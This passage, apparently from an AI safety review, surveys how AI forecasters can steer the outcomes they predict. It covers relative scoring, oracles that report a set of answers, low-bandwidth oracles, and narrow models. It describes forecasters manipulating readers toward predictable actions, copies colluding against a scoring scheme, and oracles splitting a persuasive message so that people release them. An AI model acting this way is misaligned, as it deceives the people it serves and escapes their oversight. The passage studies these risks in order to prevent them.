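If X alone understates action 1, the reader believes Y and takes action 1, and X's false report scores lower than Y's honest one. If both understate it, the reader takes action 2 and both forecasters' ordinary scores rise equally, so their relative scores stay at zero. Either could then gain 0.223 by switching to the honest report. Overstating an action also fails. If X reports 0.6 for action 2, the reader takes that action and X scores 0.253 lower than Y.

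A forecaster therefore gains nothing merely by changing the reader's choice, because the predictability of the chosen action affects its rival's score as much as its own. Once the action is settled, the rival's score is a fixed deduction from the forecaster's own, so the forecaster faces an ordinary proper scoring rule.

Hudson's main theorem covers two or more forecasters that all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities, and every forecaster reports the true probabilities for that action.

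The guarantee is weaker for actions that the reader rejects. No forecaster gains by misreporting them, but one that misreports moderately may not lose anything. A drastic misreport is risky because a rival can exploit it. If X reports 1% for action 2, Y can report 51%, get the reader to take it, and beat X by about 0.46. By the same calculation, X can safely report anything from about 8% to 50% for an action whose true figure is 25%. These forecasts are therefore not a reliable guide to why a rejected action is bad, or how bad it is.

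Hudson offers two ways to get better forecasts for rejected actions. In the first, the reader takes an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one, which makes honesty the only equilibrium. But any small error then causes disagreement, and the reader must take an action that may be terrible. The second, more practical method is a lottery like the one in Chen and colleagues' scheme, but limited to actions the reader would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Under mild conditions on the lottery, the forecasters report honestly on every action that has a chance of being picked, and the reader never has to risk a catastrophic one.

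A reader who does not want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts can use their average, provided that her preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected-utility theory. With three or more forecasters, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. Hudson shows that averaging works again if the reader occasionally leaves out a forecaster at random, or if groups of forecasters can cooperate to expose one that misreports.

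### Other scores, and many actions

A uniqueness theorem shows that any symmetric score giving these guarantees for every consistent set of preferences the reader might have must equal the forecaster's own proper score minus the average of the others' scores, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the others' forecasts. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. For example, hiring several forecasters and paying each for its own accuracy would not solve the original problem.

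The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric payments. A reader who can rate results could pay one forecaster in shares to recommend an action and another by an ordinary proper score to forecast what that action will lead to. The second forecaster can't affect the choice, and the arrangement works even if the two know different things. With Hudson's method, the reader doesn't have to rate results but must compare predicted outcomes for many actions before choosing, which may be harder than judging the one result that occurs. Which method is better depends mainly on whether the forecaster could corrupt the rating. For the intensive care unit, survival is easy to record and hard to fake, so paying by results looks reasonable. It looks much worse for an AI whose advice could change what its users want.

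A reader with many options can choose among them without getting a forecast for each. She splits the list in half and asks what will happen if her final choice comes from each half. She keeps the better half and repeats, so a million actions take about 20 comparisons. Early forecasts affect which questions come later, but every forecaster's expected relative score is zero in equilibrium, so none has a reason to prefer one set of later questions to another.

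Hudson then reduces the search to a single comparison. One forecaster first predicts which action the reader will choose, and the other forecasters compare that action with all the other actions taken together. This spares the reader most of the work, but the forecasters still have to know what the best of the remaining actions would lead to.

### Experiments with eight actions

Hudson tested relative scoring in a small artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated reader with random preferences chose among the actions, with a higher chance of taking those with more favorable forecasts. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering during training by including each forecast's effect on the reader's choice in the gradient.

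One group of models was trained on the ordinary log score. A second group was trained on the relative score against a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts. A third group used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model and score them against each other.

The models trained on the ordinary score became the most accurate about the action the reader took, because they influenced her to take predictable ones. Their accuracy averaged over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The reader's utility stopped improving at about that point, while under both kinds of relative scoring accuracy and utility continued to rise. The differences from the ordinary score were statistically significant. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself, because the worse a model's forecast for an action, the more the model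 gains by keeping the reader away from that action and the less it gains by correcting the forecast.

In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Relative scoring against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reader's choice from the gradient, which amounts to training on fixed data. The dropout version removed steering faster and more completely than training with the choice removed, but its advantage over the identical copy was not statistically significant. To explain the dropout result, Hudson speculates in an earlier version of the paper that the reader tried a wider range of actions, and in the published version that small disagreements give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action tested.

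The main results held up when Hudson switched to the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the models on historical data. But the simulated reader always chose at random, from all eight actions in the main runs and from the better half in one check, so the experiments don't directly test the theorem about a reader who always takes the best action. They also show what happens when training rewards steering, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. A developer using gradient descent can leave the reader's choice out of the gradient. Relative scoring is more useful where that isn't possible, such as when a company keeps whichever forecaster has the best live record.

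### Forecasters that know different things

The theorems assume that every forecaster has the same information. Suppose Y knows nothing and reports 50% for both actions in Othman and Sandholm's example, and the reader averages the two forecasts. If X reports honestly, the averages are 50% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2. The reader takes action 1, where Y happens to be right, and X's relative score is zero. If X instead reports 20% for action 1, the average for that action drops to 35%. The reader takes action 2, and X beats Y by 0.131.

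X makes the original misreport again, but now for the same reason as the trader in the hiring example. It has an incentive to get the reader to take the action on which its advantage over Y is largest. Y would lose from this but has too little information to prevent it.

Hudson tried to extend the theory to forecasters with private information. In a closing report on the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, he judges that a solution is unlikely to exist without unrealistic further assumptions. Part of the difficulty is that each forecaster can infer something about the others' reports from the reader's choice of action, so its best estimate for an action may differ from its best estimate given that she chose it. *Carroll Mechanisms* reaches a similar limit in a related problem, concluding that markets that pay out without ever checking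 the outcome can be truthful only if the traders have the same prior beliefs.

The disagreements in the dropout experiment did not make the models dishonest, which is mildly encouraging. But both forecasts came from the same network and training data, so neither had a large, lasting advantage over the other.

### Copies that cooperate

Using two copies of one model solves the information problem, but if the copies always give the same answer, their relative scores are zero whether the answer is true or false. Relative scoring rewards honesty only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed while choosing its own. During training, developers can enforce this by freezing one copy while they adjust the other. A capable model in live use might instead infer that the other copy will give the same answer it does, and relative scoring would then give it no incentive to be accurate.

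Forecasters can't all raise their scores by colluding, because their relative scores always add up to zero. They could still collude for a motive outside the score, which the method can't remove. In the table above, X and Y lose nothing by both reporting 0.2 for action 1. If they shared an interest in action 2, such as a bet or a common goal, their only reason not to misreport together would be the chance for one of them to gain 0.223 by deviating. Two copies with the same goal might not take that chance.

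### Actions described too loosely

A conditional forecast avoids influencing the outcome only if its condition covers everything the reader might do differently after seeing the forecast. Hudson's example is a diner who asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what she would order. A forecast that she won't enjoy her meal might lead her to order something cheap, which would make the forecast more accurate. Asking about each dish would reduce this influence, and the search method makes the longer list of options manageable.

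More detail doesn't help when many people react to a forecast and nobody chooses for them all. The newspaper can't list every combination of withdrawals that thousands of depositors might make. It could instead treat its choice of what to print as the action, and ask for the chance of a run if it prints 10% and the chance if it prints 90%. Both answers would be correct, but the editor would have to keep them private, because depositors who saw both might react differently from depositors who saw only the printed number.

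Relative scoring can still help with a single published forecast. Suppose X publishes its forecast for the candidate whose chances rise with her lead, and Y sees it and submits a forecast that stays hidden until the result. If X publishes 85%, her true chance is 74.5%, Y submits 74.5%, and X's relative quadratic score is −0.022. If X publishes 70%, her true chance is also 70%, Y submits the same figure, and X's relative score is zero, the best it can do. Subtracting Y's score removes the part of X's score that depends on how predictable the election is, so X no longer gains by exaggerating.

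This also requires Y to know as much as X, and it covers only two forecasters with fixed roles. Schitter and Abriola (2025) study prediction markets whose forecasts influence the event, and use game theory to derive how far the traders' best forecasts can be from the event's true probability. Even when the two-forecaster method works perfectly, it has the same limit as rewarding accuracy alone, because X would have no reason to publish the 10% forecast that saves the bank instead of the 90% one.

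## Self-consistent forecasts and who chooses among them

If forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, someone or something has to choose which one depositors read. Heitzig sees the danger in this choice. Several answers are often self-consistent, and a capable system could learn to pick the one whose consequences it prefers. People consult an oracle because they want its answer to inform what they do, so Heitzig tries to "remove the choice rather than the influence".

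The startup founder in Heitzig's example could receive any of three self-consistent forecasts. If the oracle announces a 10% chance of success, the chance becomes 10%, because the announcement affects how hard everyone works and how much money investors put in. Announcing 80% or 90% would also make the forecast accurate, but the 80% forecast is unstable, like the 60% forecast for the newspaper's bank.

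Hudson and Treutlein would like an oracle to choose the answer that is better for humanity. They point out that its designers would then have to specify what is better, which is the problem the designers hoped to avoid by building an oracle instead of an agent.

### Settling for any accurate forecast

A designer could require only accuracy and accept any accurate forecast the system produces. Perdomo's 2025 result makes this feasible, even if the forecaster doesn't know the reaction function, as long as forecasts influence only the outcomes and not the information used to make the forecasts.

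One method Perdomo uses balances past errors. Before each forecast, the algorithm checks whether its earlier forecasts near each possible value turned out too low or too high. If those near 100% were too low, it announces 100%, and if those near 0% were too high, it announces 0%. Otherwise it announces a value in between at which the errors cancel. After many rounds, the designer keeps the forecasting rules from every round and answers each new question with one rule drawn at random.

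The resulting forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and in checks that cover only certain groups of people or give more weight to certain forecasts. Perdomo's bound on the average error in each check halves each time the number of forecasts quadruples. With ten such checks and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.012 after a million. A large lender could collect that many cases, but a newspaper that forecasts bank runs could not.

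Random draws also help when the forecaster is a whole model. Finding a single stable model is inherently hard once influence is too strong for ordinary retraining, a problem studied in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026). *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* reports that the problem is PPAD-complete, which places it among the hardest in a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient algorithm. The same paper proves that a random mixture of models avoids this difficulty, whatever the reaction to the predictions.

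When the regulator rescues banks whenever the published risk of a run reaches 50%, the forecasts never settle if developers retrain the model only on the latest outcomes. If they retrain it on all the outcomes so far, the forecasts are 10%, 90%, 50%, 37%, 50%, 42%, 50% and 44%, and gradually approach 50%. A forecaster that draws at random from this series of models becomes stable in the long run, because no single fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower error on the same outcomes.

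These results don't help the newspaper choose among its three self-consistent forecasts. A forecaster that always announced 10% about such banks would pass every check, and so would one that always announced 90%.

### When the accurate answer is the worse one

Perdomo also shows that a calibrated forecaster can predict outcomes poorly. In his example, the event is 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster can be calibrated by switching at random between 50% and a number just above it. The event then happens half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25. A forecaster that always announced 0% or always announced 100% would be off from the event's probability by 1 point, but its average squared error would be 0.01.

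Suppose the event is that a pupil graduates, and the jump at 50% is replaced with a short flat stretch, so that exactly half the pupils graduate after any forecast between 49% and 51%. The only self-consistent forecast is then 50%, and if the school announces it, 50 of every 100 pupils graduate. If the school announced 100% instead, 99 would graduate. Insisting on an exactly correct forecast would mean that 49 fewer pupils graduate, to avoid an error of one percentage point.

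Real pupils are much less suggestible, so the example shows only what is possible. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. But a predictor rewarded for low error would score just as well by forecasting 0%, after which only one pupil in 100 would graduate, so someone still has to decide that graduating is the better outcome.

### Separate code that selects the answer

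Bengio and colleagues divide the work between a predictor and a surrounding program that they call the scaffold. The predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the system announced a given number. The scaffold uses these estimates to decide what to announce.

The predictor has to treat each announcement as an intervention, meaning something set from outside, rather than as evidence. If it treated a 90% forecast as evidence, it might infer that the bank's accounts were bad, since a good forecaster would rarely publish 90% for a healthy bank. Treated as an intervention, the forecast changes only what happens afterwards, such as how many depositors withdraw, and provides no information about the accounts. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this distinction by staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

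The question already specifies the announcement, so the predictor doesn't choose one. For the newspaper's bank, the predictor would estimate the chance of a run after each possible forecast. The scaffold would then find the self-consistent forecasts, which are 10%, 60% and 90%.

The scaffold may choose among self-consistent forecasts by audited criteria, including calibration on fixed data, results on fixed tests and lower predicted harm. If the designers count a run as the harm, it picks the 10% forecast. It also compares publishing each forecast with publishing nothing, which at this bank leaves a 20% chance of a run. Publishing 10% cuts the odds of a run by more than half, while publishing 90% multiplies them by 36, so a guardrail with a strict limit would block the 90% forecast even if it were the only self-consistent one.

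When no announcement matches its result, as with the regulator, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick the one that comes closest. Here that is 50%, which is wrong by 40 points because runs then follow at 10% of banks. If the regulator stepped in only when the risk was above 50%, a forecast of exactly 50% would still be the closest, but runs would follow at 90% of banks. Under this criterion, a detail in the regulator's rule would determine whether most of the banks failed, even though the criterion looks like a neutral measure of accuracy.

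### Where the value judgement goes

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people have to define the harmful event, and that this is a normative decision they don't resolve. Their design does move part of the value judgement to humans. The designers write down what counts as harm, so others can read the definition and object to it, which they couldn't do with a preference hidden in a trained network.

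The definition of harm can still hide important choices. Suppose investors fund the startup after a 90% forecast but not after a 10% one. If harm means that the startup fails, the scaffold outputs 90%. If harm means that investors lose money, it outputs 10%, because people who never invest can't lose anything. Both definitions sound reasonable, but they lead to opposite forecasts. A rule that counts only harm also ignores any good the startup would do. An auditor who read "prefer the forecast with lower predicted harm" would have to work through cases to notice these problems.

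The predictor, rather than a human, also estimates the harm, so a mistake about how depositors react can affect both the list of self-consistent forecasts and their ranking. Comparing each answer with silence assumes that silence is the cautious option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. For example, a hospital may do more harm by withholding a warning than by issuing an imperfect one.

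How far this brings back Hudson and Treutlein's problem depends on what the system outputs. A scaffold choosing among three numbers can do only limited damage, even if its criteria are poor. If the outputs were long reports, there might be an enormous number of self-consistent candidates, and a scaffold that searched them for the one with the least predicted harm would be choosing text for its effects on the world. That is close to what an agent does, although people would at least have written down the objective.

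### Reporting a set of probabilities

Hudson and Treutlein describe a way to get a single answer without judging which is better. The oracle forecasts a world in which people read the output of a simpler, fixed forecaster instead of its own. This gives a definite answer, but usually not a self-consistent one, as Heitzig's formula for the startup shows. If the oracle announces p, the true chance of success is

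g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

If the simple forecaster always announces 40%, the oracle answers 31%. Once people read 31%, the chance drops to 23%. Further corrections give 17%, 14%, 12% and 11%, approaching 10%.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that its designers fix in advance. Requiring only that the set contain the chance of success after the announcement would still leave the oracle with a choice. The range from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, and so do 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone.

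The test also doesn't account for how readers interpret a range. Suppose the oracle announces a range of 30% to 60%. If the founder reacts to the midpoint, 45%, her chance becomes 36%, which is inside the range. But if she is a pessimist and reacts to the low end, 30%, her chance falls to 22%, which is outside it.

Heitzig therefore requires that whatever part of the set a reader settles on, the resulting probability is in the set. The set must also contain only probabilities that some reading would produce. Ignoring the answer counts as a reading, so the set always includes the probability if no answer were given, which is 0.4 for the startup. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, even if people's reactions are discontinuous.

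The smallest set is hard to use if it can take any shape. In Heitzig's version of the example, the founder reacts to the midpoint but is also unsettled by wide ranges, which pull her chance towards 40%. The set then consists of a continuous interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and isolated points above it, including 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. Heitzig attributes the gaps to the pull, but an appendix to the paper shows that gaps can appear without it.

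Requiring the answer to be an interval removes the gaps, because an interval includes everything between its ends. The oracle can compute the interval by starting from the no-answer baseline and adding the reaction to each new end. The steps below are for a founder who reacts to the midpoint.

| Step | Interval so far | Chance of success if the founder believes the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 only | 0.31 |
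| 2 | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.17 to 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Limit | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.10 |

The oracle reports 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig proves that, under three conditions, the interval always runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach from the baseline. A higher forecast must never lower the true probability, a small change in the forecast must never make that probability jump, and the reaction to a range must never fall outside the reactions to its individual values. The founder who dislikes wide ranges also gets 0.1 to 0.4 if the answer has to be an interval.

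If a forecast has no effect on the event, the set contains only the ordinary probability. The rule is also not biased toward high or low numbers, so a question about the startup's failure would get the matching range, 0.6 to 0.9.

### What the rule leaves out

The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 omits 0.8 and 0.9 only because of the baseline, although either would come true if the oracle announced it. If the startup had a 79% chance without an answer, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.79. With an 81% chance, it would run from 0.81 to 0.90. An error of two percentage points in estimating the baseline could easily occur, and it could change the answer from mostly discouraging to very encouraging.

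Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that repeatedly correcting the forecast, starting from the baseline, will never reach the other self-consistent values. This is true, but the founder doesn't have to go through those corrections herself, and hearing a forecast of 90% would immediately give her a 90% chance.

Heitzig offers a variant for designers who want to treat all self-consistent forecasts alike. It reports the smallest suitable set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent forecast, which for the startup runs from 0.1 to 0.9. An investor learns from this only that the outcome is probably not certain either way, which she already knew. The regulator example gives an equally wide answer even under the original rule. If the regulator reacts to the midpoint, and the chance of a run with no forecast announced is anywhere between 10% and 90%, the oracle reports 10% to 90%.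 The wide range is accurate, because the risk depends on the announcement, but it gives a depositor little help in deciding whether to withdraw.

A vague answer can still be better for the people it concerns. A founder who reacts to the midpoint of the range she hears has an 18% chance of success after hearing 0.1 to 0.4, a 42% chance after hearing 0.1 to 0.9, and a 40% chance with no answer. The narrower range is more informative, but it more than halves her chances, even though the oracle had no choice in what to report. Removing that choice prevents the oracle from pursuing hidden aims, but its answer can still do harm.

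It also leaves the designers to choose between the two rules, a choice Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. They make it before they know the questions, so they can't easily tailor it to a particular founder, but it affects her more than most of the facts she might ask about.

Heitzig sees the rule as a possible way to choose reports in Bengio and colleagues' scaffold, which announces one number and would have to be adapted to report a set. A network would predict the outcome of each hypothetical report, and a separate search would find the set. Because each prediction is a single probability, the developers could train the network with an ordinary proper score, as long as the choice of set sends no training signal back to the network.

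Both designs depend on predictions about announcements that nobody makes, and Heitzig lists learning such predictions as an unsolved problem. Suppose the network wrongly puts the founder's baseline at 81% instead of 40%. The search then reports a range of 81% to 90%, the founder reacts to the midpoint, and her chance rises to 86%. The outcome falls inside the reported range, so nobody can detect the error from the record. Consequence-invariant training should give the network no incentive to make such an error, but only cases in which people receive no answer can reveal an accidental error about the baseline.

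## The case for narrower prediction tasks

The case for narrow prediction tasks is that people can avoid many of the problems of self-influencing prediction by choosing carefully what they ask an AI to predict and how it may answer. When forecasts can't affect the outcome, there is only one self-consistent forecast, so no one has to choose among several. For example, a forecast of rain tomorrow doesn't make rain any more likely.

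A forecast can be narrow in its subject, the number of possible answers, how soon it is scored, or the size of its audience. A task can be narrow in some of these respects and broad in others. A newspaper's forecast of one company's share price next week has a narrow subject and is scored soon, but anyone can read it and trade on it.

### Subjects that a forecast can't affect

When the influence slope is zero, a forecaster can't raise its score on a question by steering the outcome, however capable it is. A small slope is nearly as good, because under the quadratic score the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by the slope times the forecast's distance from one half. The results below are for an event with a self-consistent forecast of 70%.

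| Influence slope | Best-scoring forecast | True probability | Error | Gain in score from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 70.1% | about 1 point | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 10.5 points | 0.018 |

Raising the slope from 0.05 to 0.3, a factor of six, increases the error about tenfold and the reward for steering about 80-fold. At a slope of 0.05, steering gains the forecaster about as much as correcting an honest mistake of one percentage point. Someone choosing questions for an AI therefore doesn't need to limit them to ones its forecasts can't influence at all.

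The slope depends on the quantity being scored, not on the general topic. A hurricane forecast can lead a city to evacuate, but the evacuation doesn't change the hurricane's path, so a forecaster scored on the path gains nothing from it. If the same forecaster were scored on the number of deaths, its slope would be far from zero. The slope also depends on how the quantity is measured. After the apparent tampering with the Paris weather sensor, we can't assume that a forecast has no effect on the recorded temperature, because a forecast that attracts bets may also lead someone to tamper with the sensor.

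A protein's folded shape doesn't depend on any prediction, but a laboratory may use predictions to decide which proteins to measure. A forecaster scored only on the proteins that get measured could raise its score by directing laboratories to the ones that are easy to predict. Scoring it on a list of proteins fixed in advance would remove that opportunity.

Forecasts can't affect the past, so Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model only about times before its own construction. It might estimate, for example, what happened in the months after its training data ended. This works only if the model represents itself as outside that period. Otherwise, it might answer as if it could influence events there. The researchers also worry that a model could treat its own existence as a given and skew its estimates of the past toward events that would lead to it.

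### A list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the answers instead of the subject. People read every answer, but the oracle has to pick each one from a list of options that its designers believe are harmless. In the most extreme version, the only choices are yes and no.

The design guards against a message that tricks people into releasing the oracle. The designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. A limit of 5 bits leaves 32 possible answers, few enough for people to check one by one, whereas a message of 100 lower-case letters and spaces could be any of about 10¹⁴³.

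The designers also set the reward for each question separately. If they ask which of five companies' shares will do best next week, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best, 0.75 for the second best, and so on down to 0 for the worst. The oracle must optimize only the reward for its current answer. If it also optimized later rewards, it could send a dangerous message a few bits at a time.

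A permitted answer can still change the event it describes, so Armstrong and O'Rourke add a test for choosing questions. The list of permitted answers includes a blank one. The designers work out which answer would be correct most often if the oracle left its answer blank, and which would be correct most often if people read it. If the two are the same, the question is "top answer preserving", and the oracle will give the answer it would have given if nobody were reading.

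Suppose the question is whether the candidate with the slope of 0.3 will win, and readers treat yes as a forecast of 100% and no as a forecast of 0%. Her chance is 70% if the oracle gives no answer. If it answers yes, her chance rises to 79%, and so does the chance that the answer is right. If it answers no, her chance falls to 49%, so the answer is right 51% of the time. Yes is the best answer whether or not people read it, so the question passes the test. The test removes a reason for the oracle to steer the outcome, but announcing the answer still raises her chance by nine percentage points.

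The question "Will depositors run on the newspaper's bank?" fails the test. If the oracle gives a blank answer, the chance of a run is 20%, so "no" would be right 80% of the time if nobody read it. Once people read the answer, "no" is right 91.9% of the time and "yes" is right 94.6% of the time. An oracle rewarded for being right therefore answers "yes", which raises the chance of a run from 20% to 94.6%. Even a one-bit answer can cause this harm, because the harm comes from how depositors react to the answer and not from anything clever in the message.

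Limiting the answers therefore works much better against persuasion than against self-fulfilling forecasts, in line with the results of Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues for a single probability. The test for questions is also hard to apply in practice, because the designers must know what would happen after each answer, and often they won't.

One advantage of the low-bandwidth oracle over the counterfactual oracle is that people can judge its answers themselves. A funder could ask which research project on a list is most promising, then pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice turned out, which the funder could judge entirely subjectively. But subjective judgement would give the oracle an incentive to choose projects whose results impress people.

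### How two harmless answers can combine

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of 1,024 banks is most likely to fail this month, but doesn't trust any answer longer than 5 bits. It sorts the banks into 32 groups of 32, then asks one oracle for the group and another for the position within it. Neither answer identifies a bank by itself, but the two together do, and if the result leaks, depositors may rush to withdraw their money from a sound bank.

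Neither oracle is rewarded until a bank fails. If each can anticipate the other's answer, both gain by naming a bank whose depositors are easy to frighten. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the same danger in a case where each oracle supplies half of a message that persuades people to release them both. Two answers may still be unsafe together even if a list includes only answers that are safe on their own.

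The danger disappears if people can check each part before they ask for the next. An engineer looking for a break in a cable can ask which half contains it, test that half, settle the reward and then ask about a smaller section. The bank question can't be divided like this, because the regulator can't confirm the group until the bank has failed.

### Early deadlines and small audiences

An early deadline is meant to leave too little time for a forecast to change anything. If the forecaster ignores everything after the deadline, an early deadline also discourages it from accepting a bad score now to get easier questions later. Hudson and Treutlein nevertheless doubt that early deadlines will make predictions safe.

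Suppose a company grades its forecaster every evening. If the grade depends on how likely the open forecasts look that evening, the forecaster can gain immediately by changing people's opinions, however short the forecasts' deadlines are. If the grade depends only on forecasts settled that day, the forecaster has no reason to be accurate about next month. It could forecast a month ahead by chaining together thirty one-day forecasts, each starting from the situation the previous one predicted. But if the company publishes the whole chain on the first day, people have a month to react to it.

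A deadline protects an event from a forecast's influence only if people can't react before it passes. Drivers can change their route within minutes, and traders can act within seconds, as the late pushes in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts showed.

Forecasts with early deadlines are more useful for measuring influence. Detecting a slope of 0.03 takes roughly 374,000 independent cases, and a traffic service that makes hourly forecasts for 1,000 roads collects that many cases in 16 days. It would need more, though, because jams on neighbouring roads aren't independent.

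Showing a forecast to fewer people can also reduce its influence, but what those people control matters more than how many there are. An election forecast that reaches only a few supporters has little effect, whereas a single regulator who decides on rescues can determine whether a bank survives. Similarly, the only person who sees a patient's predicted risk may be the doctor who decides on the treatment.

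Secrecy has a cost too, because outsiders can't check the record of a forecaster whose forecasts are confidential.

### Forecasters that know little about people

A forecaster might also be unable to steer its readers because it doesn't understand them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a mistake in building it could produce an AI that uses what it knows about people against them. An AI that had learned only physics would have much less knowledge to misuse in this way.

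Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system's work is easier to check if the system has no model of people. In their example, an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and experts review the plan. If the AI has no model of people, the experts' approval is fairly good evidence that the plan works. If it models people, it may have found a plan that merely looks good to experts. Even if the AI has no such model, reviewers who keep adjusting it until its plans look right may end up selecting a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it occurs only when people revise the system, not every time the system searches for a plan.

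A forecaster's ignorance of its own situation could offer similar protection, since it can't plan for readers' reactions if it doesn't know it has readers. But a system can steer outcomes without planning to. The recommenders that Krueger and colleagues simulated had no knowledge of psychology, yet selection on live results made them change users' interests faster. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* also points out that an AI without situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people are using it) could still be involved in a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. Repeated retraining can lead a model to forecast a 90% chance of a bank run even if it has no concept of a reader.

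Ignorance of people also reduces a forecaster's accuracy most on the questions where it would protect most. A forecaster needs some understanding of depositors to predict a bank run well. It can predict rain without understanding anyone, but it couldn't influence the rain anyway. For tasks like weather forecasting, ignorance of people is an additional safeguard, useful mainly if the forecaster turns out to pursue more than its current score.

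Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their arguments as decisive. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to make good use of an AI that knows nothing about human preferences, and that tasks that seem unrelated to people still contain clues about them. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Oversight also has a drawback, because people who correct an AI's reasoning teach it something about themselves.

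### Building models that know less

Developers can now limit what a language model learns about some subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data. Their largest filtered models needed 7,000 times as much computing power as unfiltered models to learn medicine equally well. Filtering worked better in larger models, and removing tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents did.

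*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the same idea to knowledge related to biological weapons. A blocklist flagged suspicious documents and a small classifier checked them, using less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. *DETER* (2026) reports that this kind of filtering can remain effective even when attackers extensively retrain a model on the excluded subject. It tests whether developers can also use the excluded documents during training to make that knowledge harder to add back.

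A filter can recognise text about medicine or biological weapons, but it would have much more trouble with knowledge of people, because almost everything people write shows how they think and what persuades them. Removing text about AI forecasters and their readers looks more practical, since there is far less of it. A model might then take longer to discover that its forecasts affect events, but a capable one could probably still work this out from examples involving human forecasters.

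Developers could instead train a model on a single subject from the start. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for this in fields such as engineering and medicine. It describes a structural analysis model that learns from validated physics simulations and can't handle questions about anything else. The paper treats this inability as a deliberate safety feature, because a general model may give a confident but wrong answer to an unfamiliar question. Its argument concerns errors, not steering, but a model trained only on simulated beams and bridges would also have no information about its users.

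Training on one subject doesn't always work. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones among 16 hidden positions in a string was odd or even. Forty of the networks were also trained on four easier versions, each involving four of those positions, and 27 of them learned the hard task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard task learned it. A skill that builds on simpler ones may therefore require training on more than the task it will be used for.

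Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived and note that developers can train many specialised systems on their own subject alone. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a huge collection of text. Weather and protein models also seem suited to this narrow training, whereas a forecaster of government policy would have to know about economics, law, politics and people.

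They also tried to narrow general models by cutting parts out, a method called pruning. In their small networks, the skills often overlapped, so an unwanted skill could partly survive even aggressive pruning. Further training with a penalty that favoured simpler networks removed the unwanted skill. They then pruned a language model to specialise it in Python code, and found this more efficient than training a small model from scratch. However, they didn't check whether the pruned language model had lost its other skills and knowledge, and a small model that is good at one task may still contain a lot of information about people.

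### A narrow question doesn't imply a narrow model

In practice, the AI answering a narrow question is often a general one. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent systems in any domain were general systems, and that developers usually made specialised models by training a general one further. *SoSBench* (2025) tested six language models specialised in scientific subjects and found that they offered "no added safety". One biology model was the most harmful of all the models tested. These results show that a model with expertise in one field isn't necessarily limited to that field, though the benchmark measured whether models would help with misuse, not whether they would steer their forecasts.

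Some limits on a task still work when a general model performs it. A general model has no more influence on tomorrow's rain than a weather model does, and it can be restricted to two permitted answers regardless of its knowledge. But using a general model removes any protection that relied on the model's limited knowledge. If the model optimizes for its later scores, it can use its general knowledge to work out how today's answers will affect tomorrow's questions.

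A narrow subject doesn't ensure weak influence either. Hubinger and colleagues' share-price model predicts a single number, but its users trade on the prediction and so help determine the price. A narrow model can also do harm without optimizing for influence over events, like the survival model in van Amsterdam and colleagues' hypothetical radiotherapy example. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, cites the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof that narrowness doesn't guarantee safety.

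The same paper explains why narrow systems are still easier to control. To build one, developers have to specify the task precisely, inspect the training data and compare the outputs with known answers. An output such as a risk score also clearly separates the machine's judgement from the person's responsibility. Narrow outputs make influence easier to measure as well. An experimenter can randomly raise or lower a risk score and observe the effect, but there is no obvious way to do the same with a policy essay. The paper warns that rules designed for narrow systems may fail as public services adopt general-purpose AI.

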